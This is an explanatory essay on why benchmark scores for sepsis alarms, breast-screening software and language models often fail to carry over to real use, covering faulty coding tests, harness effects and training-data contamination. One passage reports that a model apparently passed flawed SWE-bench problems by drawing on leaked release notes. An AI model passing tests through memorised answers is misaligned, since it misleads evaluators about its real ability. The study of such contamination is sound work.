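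A patient's score might pass 25 on Monday, fall, and pass 25 again on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis begins. Scoring by patient counts one success and ignores Monday's alert, but scoring by prediction counts that alert as false, as it would have been for the nurse who answered it. Scoring by patient also relies on knowing when sepsis will begin, which nobody on the ward knows. This method favors the model too, because patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alarms.

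Other studies found a smaller gap between the two methods. In the four health systems, the AUC for individual predictions was between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model, but their AUC per patient was similar to the others', so the lack of retraining is probably not the whole explanation. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, and comparing patients at the same hour keeps that pattern from raising the model's measured performance. The studies agree much more closely on false alarms. Only 3% to 5% of alerts in the four health systems were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, compared with about 4% within eight hours in Boston.

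Evaluating the alarm by patient is reasonable if staff use its score once, to put a patient on a watchlist. If the score triggers repeated pop-ups, evaluating it by prediction is closer to what staff experience.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who get many false alarms tend to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. The number of alerts can also change without warning. Michigan Medicine reports that alerts from the first version jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

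Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after each one. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with an eight-hour mute, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

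None of these studies measured whether the second version saves lives. A few other sepsis tools have reported benefits, but Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's. In that study, Cull's team found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced alerts from the first version. The study compared patients before and after the change, using billing codes to identify who had sepsis. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no one.

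According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the alarm in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

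## When did benchmark gains carry over to use?

Nobody knows how often benchmark gains carry over, because nobody has tracked what became of every record-setting system. But there are some clear successes. In a Swedish trial, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. A sepsis alarm trained in North Carolina also ranked patients well in Ohio. On the contest website Kaggle, scores usually hold on new data of the same kind, which is a weaker sort of success.

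### The cases people remember

Failures like Google Flu Trends are well known partly because they were failures. People have little reason to write about a program that reads zip codes correctly every day. Outside the field, Netflix's decision not to use the winning blend is better known than its years of using matrix factorization.

Suppose 100 systems set benchmark records, and 70 of them work well in use while 30 disappoint. If people write about ten of the disappointments and two of the successes, a reader will conclude that five in six failed, when only three in ten did.

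Selection can also hide failures. A company that drops a disappointing system has little reason to publish the results, and many users, such as the British police forces that kept no count of false matches, never collect the data needed to spot a problem. Valan, Prakash and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* that most machine learning algorithms never undergo external validation, and that performance varies among those that do. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

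The closest thing to a count of how often benchmark gains carried over is a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues, which found that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined in detail were of potential clinical use. The review covered a whole group of models rather than only the notorious ones, but their developers had worked in a hurry during the first months of the pandemic.

### Reused test sets on Kaggle

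Researchers have checked many cases for one possible cause of failure, overfitting to a reused test set. Kaggle contests are well suited to this check because the site splits each test set, as Netflix did, into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests. They included every contest that had at least 1,000 submissions and used one of five common metrics, rather than selecting known failures. If contestants had overfitted to the public part of the test data, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones.

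In the 34 contests scored on accuracy, the average gap was usually less than two percentage points in either direction, and the gaps centred on zero. Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. One had not split its data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, so chance alone could change the scores substantially. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

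The best entries had gone through the most adjustment, so the team also looked at the top tenth separately. In a contest to predict what customers of the insurer Allstate would buy, these entries scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. With almost 200,000 test items, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.2 points, so this was probably overfitting. But it was small, even after more than 24,000 submissions.

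Contestants can overfit to the public leaderboard if they try hard enough. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting settings to raise its score.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view, saying that contestants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. Part of its evidence is a chart of the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. This evidence has the same selection problem, because the worst contests do not show what usually happens. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) agrees with Roelofs and colleagues and notes that ImageNet models also kept their ranking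 on new photographs.

These results make repeated use of a test set a less likely explanation for the failures elsewhere, at least when the test set is large. They do not show that the winning models would have worked in deployment. Kaggle usually splits its test items at random, so the private part comes from the same customers, cameras or hospitals as the public part, in the same period. Google Flu Trends passed a harder test, on 42 later weeks, and still went wrong. Roelofs and colleagues did not study distribution shift, but because of the large gap in the contest without a random split, they suggested that such shift may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set. Kaggle scores also cannot show whether a contest's sponsor used the winning model, or whether anyone benefited if it did.

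### Two generations of breast screening software

Breast screening allows a closer comparison because two generations of software have helped radiologists find cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). The older kind, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for mammography in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost more than $400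 million a year.

The early evidence came mainly from laboratory studies, which measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Results in ordinary practice were worse. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, mentions a 2007 study by Joshua Fenton's team that found no gain in accuracy at clinics using the software. At the seven clinics in that study that introduced it, biopsies per 1,000 mammograms rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed (4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after).

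Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but other research suggests that the software can lower sensitivity because radiologists more often overlook a visible cancer when it has not been marked.

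Good laboratory results were not enough because the software made so many false marks. Even on the most optimistic estimate, it would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To do so, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and the radiologist would have to dismiss them all without dismissing the mark on the extra cancer.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports an English trial with 31,057 women in which the software replaced a second radiologist and found almost as many cancers. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with the software found 198. Radiologists using the software recalled slightly more women for further tests (3.9%, compared with 3.4%). This result is compatible with the American ones, because matching a second reader is different from improving on what a radiologist usually does alone.

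### The Swedish trial

MASAI ("Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence") tested newer software based on deep learning. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious findings for them.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced reading work by 44%. If two radiologists each read the same 1,000 mammograms, they do 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If every mammogram was read at least once, only about 120 of the 1,000 were read twice.

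The trial mainly tested whether less reading would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. There were 82 interval cancers with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without (1.76 per 1,000).

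A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Lund University's headline included "Fewer missed cancer cases", which the trial had not established, and AuntMinnie's, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, had the result backwards.

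The table compares the two generations of software. The last two figures for MASAI, the cancers found at screening with and without the software, are calculated from the trial's interval cancers and sensitivities.

| | Computer-aided detection, US, 2003–2009 | MASAI, Sweden, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Past records | Randomised trial |
| Sensitivity with software | 85.3% | 80.5% |
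| Sensitivity without it | 87.3% | 73.8% |
| Specificity with software | 91.6% | 98.5% |
| Specificity without it | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000, with software | 4.1 | about 6.4 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000, without it | 4.1 | about 5 |

The American and Swedish sensitivities can't be compared, because the American study followed women for up to one year and the Swedish one, MASAI, for two. Within MASAI, though, the increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase.

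The extra cancers are harder to interpret. The calculation behind the table implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If all of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Doctors might have found many of the others later, in which case earlier treatment could help. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers fall into each group. Encouragingly, there were fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 with AI and 59 without), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a description of the data.

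MASAI is still much stronger evidence than most systems have, because it measured what happened to women after screening, not just how the software scored on old images. According to AuntMinnie, it was also the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results as of early 2026.

### Sepsis alarms with better results

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a neural network that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis every hour. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a team from several professions designed a workflow for it in 2016, before the hospital began using the system. It has run in routine care at Duke since November 2018.

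In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), first released as a preprint, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health in Ohio. The model was trained on Duke patients treated in 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio visits were from 2020 and 2021. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, so the model still ranked patients well in a different state, type of hospital and period. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, says such results remain uncommon among sepsis models.

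Alarm performance varied much more between departments. According to the preprint, when the team set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27% at one of the smaller ones. That smaller department had the highest AUC, 0.960. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which would make it harder to get 20% of alerts correct.

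The study also has limits that make the model look better. It used past records, so the alerts could not affect any patient's care. It left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving. As in the Mass General Brigham study of Epic's model, the many emergency patients with minor problems probably raised the AUC. The definition of sepsis differed from the one in the Michigan test of Epic's first version, so the AUC is not directly comparable with the 0.63 found there.

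The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) has been studied in patients, but with a weaker design than MASAI's. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review by Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), describes its use at five hospitals with about 590,000 patients. The AUC was 0.97 in the developers' own data and 0.88 in live use, and about 27% of alerts were correct. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients got treatment sooner, and the study reported lower mortality.

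The TREWS study had no comparison group of patients treated without the tool. Staff might confirm alerts faster on a quiet, well-staffed ward, where patients would also get better care in other ways. Mortality would then be lower after quick confirmations even if the alerts made no difference. Papareddy and colleagues add that critics objected to leaving out false detections and patients who had already received antibiotics. They mention a clinical trial that compared another tool, InSight, with usual care and linked it to shorter stays in intensive care. A meta-analysis of sepsis warning systems also found lower mortality, but they still consider the clinical impact of AI early warning tools largely uncertain.

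### What the successes had in common

MASAI, TREWS and Sepsis Watch were all tested with patients at the hospitals or clinics where staff might use them, although the Sepsis Watch test in Ohio used only past records. Each also had a defined job. In MASAI, the risk score determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram, so staff did not have to work out how to use it. Radiologists using computer-aided detection in American clinics did all their usual work and also had to dismiss thousands of false marks.

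This fits Wong and colleagues' advice to hospitals about the new version of Epic's sepsis model: test it locally, plan for false alarms in the workflow and silence repeated alerts. But a handful of successes is weak evidence that these steps cause success. The proven successes will always be systems that somebody tested, because a good trial is how people find out that a system works. Other systems may work just as well without a trial.

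Some disappointing systems had the same features. Google's eye disease program had a clear task and went through a prospective study in Thai clinics, but patients had to make unnecessary journeys until the researchers changed the referral rule.

The breast screening comparison cannot settle the question either, because the algorithm, the workflow, the country and the type of study all differed. In the English trial of 2008, older software did about as well as a second radiologist when it had that job, which suggests that the software's role may matter. A direct test would give two groups of radiologists the same software, letting it decide who reads each mammogram in one group and only mark suspicious spots in the other.

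## What do these episodes predict about language models?

All five causes of the earlier failures have turned up again in tests of language models from 2025 and 2026. In one trial, models identified a medical condition about 95% of the time from a carefully prepared description, but members of the public using the same models identified it only about 34% of the time. The older episodes are therefore useful for deciding what to check before relying on a score. They are much less useful for predicting how large a shortfall will be or how long it will last, because language models do many jobs and follow new instructions, and better versions replace them within months.

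Some recent tests also made models look worse than they were. A well-known coding test rejected correct answers, and the software that connected one model to a set of puzzle games cut the model's score from 98.6% to 62.7%.

### Medical advice with and without a user

A correct sepsis alert doesn't help a patient if nobody acts on it, and a language model's correct answer can be wasted in the same way. Bean and other researchers measured this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, three leading models of the time. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given complete descriptions. When people discussed the problem with a model, the figure fell below 34.5%, and a control group without AI did at least as well.

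The trial also covered what the patient should do, such as stay at home or go to hospital. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on this question was 56% for the models alone and 44% for people using them. This drop is much smaller, but it started from a lower level, because the models were mediocre at this more important question even with all the information.

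Raman and colleagues then split the 61-point drop on conditions into steps, using the trial's own data.

| Who described the case, and whose answer counted | Correct condition | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's description, model's answer | 95% | |
| User's description in one message, model's answer | 83% | 12 |
| Conversation with the user, model's answer | 64% | 19 |
| Conversation with the user, user's final answer | 34% | 30 |

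About half of the loss therefore came from what people told the model and how the conversation went, and the other half from what people decided to believe afterwards. Sivanathan and colleagues say that the models often named the right condition during the conversation, but the user's final decision did not include it. The split depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues made the changes, and they warn that it may not hold for other studies.

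A doctor would ask questions to make up for a vague description. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the information to 20% of a full history, the share of cases in which a model identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A patient with bleeding around the brain may mention a headache but not that the pain peaked within seconds. Without a follow-up question, a model will probably suggest a tension headache.

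Having trained users doesn't remove the problem. In a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, also described by Sivanathan and colleagues, a model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of consultations included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those consultations, or about 4.6% of all consultations. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed. We cannot tell whether the model made care better or worse without knowing how often the clinicians make harmful decisions unaided.

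### A coding test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software. Each problem comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and includes a description of a fault and the code from before someone fixed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests used to check it. The change must pass every test, which is a proxy for having fixed the fault.

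OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier version of the benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

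A review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct answer did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a sound solution with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the description did not include. For one mathematical problem, the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three. The other seven had a mix of faults.

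The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best score, 80.9%, may have been close to the highest a model could reach through ability alone. That limit could be lower, because the audit did not cover the problems that o3 usually solved. It could also be higher, because some models passed faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the release notes of the software it was fixing.

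OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. It has an interest in which tests people use because it develops competing models, but here it was criticising its own benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Even perfect tests would miss much of what makes software good. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite research that found security weaknesses in nearly 40% of the solutions from code-writing systems with high test scores. In a study by Abaluck and others, which Raman and colleagues describe, health workers' opinions were the proxy, as star ratings were at Netflix. The workers liked the notes they wrote with a language model's help and reconsidered which medical tests to order, but the model did not improve their ability to order tests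 for the patients who needed them.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player finishes and how few actions it takes compared with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

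ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results for one model in September, each with a different harness. A harness is the software a language model needs to play a game. It shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can still use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long, using features OpenAI designed.

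| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use the maximum setting. The model scored higher on the second harness with no extra reasoning than on the standard one with maximum reasoning.

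OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with another model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

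OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings in its own products, since those are what customers get. ARC Prize replies that a common, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general system should cope with it. Both arguments are reasonable, because the two organizations want the score for different purposes. A buyer should care more about the score with OpenAI's settings, although neither score shows how the model would do on work other than puzzles.

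Press reports mixed scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch story compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Similarly, in earlier tests on dinner-party speech, error rates depended on whether the organisers told the systems who was speaking.

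The form of a question can matter too. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven consumer AI systems 32 real patient cases, most with an X-ray or scan. Six cases appeared both as a multiple-choice question and as an open one. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 changed with the format, ten in favour of the open question and six in favour of multiple choice. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to format, but some of the changes could be chance, because each system answered each version only once and may answer differently if asked again.

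### Test questions in the training data

In the older contests, hindsight usually meant adjusting a system after seeing its scores. Kaggle's records suggest this did little harm when the test set was large. Language models have a more direct problem, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that can include the test questions and answers. The closest earlier case is the Switchboard phone calls, where most of the test speakers were also in the training data.

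*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. One copied a misspelling, "examble", from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if both the question and the reference answer matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

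They then marked every leaked item wrong and calculated the average score again. The last column covers HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Base model | Average score | Leaked items marked wrong | Share of HumanEval reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 73.8% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9.1% |

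After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, but a model that can program at all would presumably have solved more of the problems without having seen them. Adjusted scores can also be too high, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found much less reason to worry about rankings. They compared 47 public models' answers to original test questions with their answers to reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Across 3,691 questions, the rankings on the original and reworded versions were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect memorisation,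 since models deliberately trained on one test lost up to 17 places on it. It misses models trained on the reworded questions instead.

The two results are compatible. If every developer's data contains about the same leaked questions, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. ERNIE's data seems to have contained far more leaked questions than its rivals' data. Xiao and Cheng also tested older models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, so their results cannot show whether leaks have since become less evenly spread across developers. Image classifiers tested on new photographs had similarly kept a stable order while scoring much lower.

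*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked test data can raise scores in a controlled experiment. A small model trained on about 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six tests. When the training set included three copies of the tests, the average was 53.3%, about 11 points higher. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average more, to 61.2%.

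Finished models also show signs that test material leaked into their training data. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, another model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize says that Gemini 3 used the correct number code for colours in an older version of the puzzles, although the prompt had not explained the code.

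Testers can look for memorisation by altering the questions, without having to catch a model reciting answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a comparison on 89 coding tasks in which testers had changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder, as the choice of photographs did when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test.

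### Which people set the human score

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a game could count as solvable even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed. *VISTA* (2026) explains that the organisers tested the games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game for the first time, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If four of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 40, because the organisers use the upper of the two middle values and ignore the six who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on this scale. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the method makes the baseline stricter than an average person's performance. Earlier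 baselines, such as the one set by hurried crowdworkers on the SQuAD reading test, had usually understated human performance.

Other recent benchmarks define the human score quite differently:

| Source | People | AI help | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VISTA*, on ARC-AGI-3 | Ten first-time players per game | None | Median of those who finished |
| *AppSci-Bench* (2026), on building scientific software agents | Two per task | A coding assistant | Each attempt separately |
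| *TasteVal* (2026), on designing experiments | At least two of 24 researchers per task | A model that wrote the code | Best attempt |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal | Adults with upper secondary education, representative of the population | Same tools as the AI system | Range of human performance |

*TasteVal* paid its experts to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, then used the best result, a demanding standard like taking the best of three careful transcribers on Switchboard. In *AppSci-Bench*, the people could use Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the system they were competing with. That is realistic, since programmers now work with such tools, but the result shows what a person adds to the model rather than what the person could do alone.

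Wei et al. (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines for language models, found shortcomings in the methods, and published a checklist of what researchers should report. When a model is said to match human performance, it is still necessary to ask which people it was compared with, how much time they had and what help they were given, as it was for speech recognition in 2017.

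### Where the comparison weakens

Most of the older systems did one job, whereas a language model's results vary widely even within a single field. Sivanathan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 beat senior doctors at every stage of diagnosis on real emergency cases, but clinicians had already written up those cases as tidy text. In the *ClinEdge* test, newer consumer systems gave acceptable answers in only 21% of attempts, but its makers chose cases they expected a model to fail. Neither result is an estimate of ordinary performance. A language model's failure in one use is therefore weak evidence about its performance in another.

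Developers can also change a language model's behaviour without rebuilding it. Google left its flu formula alone for almost four years, whereas two settings greatly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the puzzle games. But instructions do not prevent every error. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which models based their reasoning on invented clinical details, such as a laboratory result for a test that does not exist, in 50% to 82% of cases, a range that includes attempts to prevent this. Because changes are easy to make, the product people use may also behave differently from the version that testers scored.

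Language models also improve quickly. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best scores went from below 1% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. By contrast, many hospitals were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm seven years after its release. Fast replacement makes old failures less relevant but leaves little time for trials. Bean's trial is one of the best tests of medical advice with real users, but the models it tested already have successors.

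Language models are also already in use, so they rarely fail as the winning Netflix blend did, by never being deployed. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the patient records system of an academic medical centre. Staff used it 74,729 times between September 2025 and April 2026 but rated only 1,196 of its answers, or 1.6%. In the later months they rejected about 39% of the answers they rated. That rate may not hold for all answers, because people may be more likely to rate a bad one. Junior doctors also used the system often but rarely rated its answers, while nurses gave many more ratings.

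Unell and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would reject an answer before the model gave it. A program that used only the question had an AUC of 0.62. When it also used the person's job, their department and which of two models would answer, its AUC was 0.72. Whether an answer was useful therefore depended partly on who asked, which most benchmarks don't record. The British police's face searches showed that heavy use is not evidence of benefit.

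Some of the old examples may no longer cause errors in current systems. Models passed the human baselines on the original reading tests years ago, and image-text models handle unusual camera angles much better than the classifiers of 2018 did. Testing a current model with the Super Bowl trick from 2017 would reveal little about its weaknesses.

### Will the gap last?

Mondal and Bhardwaj see a lasting gap between benchmarks and usefulness. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, including Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis alarm, and sorted the failures into three kinds. In some, developers optimised a proxy for the real goal. In others, they measured what people achieved while using the tool but ignored whether those people learned anything or lost skills. In the rest, good average results hid bad ones for particular groups. Because Mondal and Bhardwaj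 looked specifically for documented failures, their cases show that the gap recurs in several fields but not how often systems avoid it.

The stronger argument for a lasting gap is that incentives lead developers to train towards any test that matters. ARC Prize gave its older puzzles a private test set and tried to make every puzzle different. But it now believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models had little left to work out during the test. If this argument is right, a better benchmark would restore the link between scores and usefulness only until developers trained towards it too.

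On the other view, the old failures were largely due to timing. Companies sold or announced systems before they were good enough, or before anyone had tested them with their intended users. Better models would solve the first problem, and slower adoption would solve the second. Epic's sepsis model and breast screening software both did better in their second generation. ARC Prize also argues that rising scores on its first puzzles, from late 2024, signalled the arrival of reasoning models that went on to make coding tools commercially successful. ARC Prize is judging its own benchmark in hindsight, but test scores and real use did at least rise together in this case.

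The two views predict different results:

| Possible evidence | If the gap lasts | If it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating Bean's trial with newer models | Models do better alone, but users barely beat the control group | Users clearly beat the control group |
| Giving each new generation altered test questions | Scores drop by about as much each time | The drop shrinks |
| Testing with local users before wide adoption | Each new use brings new failures | Most failures appear early and developers fix them |

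There is not yet enough evidence to decide between them. The drops of 13 and 16 points on altered coding tasks suggest that the problem persists in late 2026, but they cover only two models at one time, which is too little to establish a trend. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 is itself a benchmark result, so it cannot show that benchmark results now carry over better to real use. Trials that could settle the question are scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, of which 19 were randomised trials that followed patients or clinicians forward in time using real-world data.

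Raman and colleagues' split of the gap in the medical trial suggests that each view may be right about part of it. A better model could understand a vague description and ask for the missing symptom, which would recover some of the first 31 points. They argue that no benchmark can measure the other 30, because those depend on what people do with the answer. A better model might recover some of those too by stating its conclusion more clearly, but only a study with users would show this. Raman and colleagues recommend testing first on benchmarks, then in real conversations, and finally on people's decisions, which is slower than releasing a model based on its benchmark scores.

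### What the older record can support

The older episodes are most useful for deciding which questions to ask about a new result, such as what the study left out. Studies of eye disease software often excluded photographs that the program had rejected, which made it look more accurate than clinics would find it. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a recent study of an autonomous primary care system that also excluded cases. The system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations, but that figure included only cases above a certain level of confidence. Agreement on the excluded cases was 87.0%.

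The older episodes are less useful for predicting the size of a shortfall. In recent results, leaked questions raised one model's score by 1.3 points and another's by 16.6, a change of harness made a difference of 36 points, and accuracy fell by 61 points when members of the public answered with the model's help instead of the model answering alone. An average of the older shortfalls would not have predicted any of these differences, and the famous older cases are a biased sample.

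It is also uncertain whether a benchmark score will be too high or too low. Most of the older tests overstated the systems' abilities, but the faulty coding tests and the standard game harness understated them. A hospital or company that marked down every published score by a fixed amount would sometimes reject a model that works.

The record also cannot show how long a shortfall will last. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for most of two years before Google changed the formula, while GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the puzzle games was out of date within weeks. Duration matters most for the medical trial, and nobody will know whether its result still holds until someone repeats it with current models and a new group of users.
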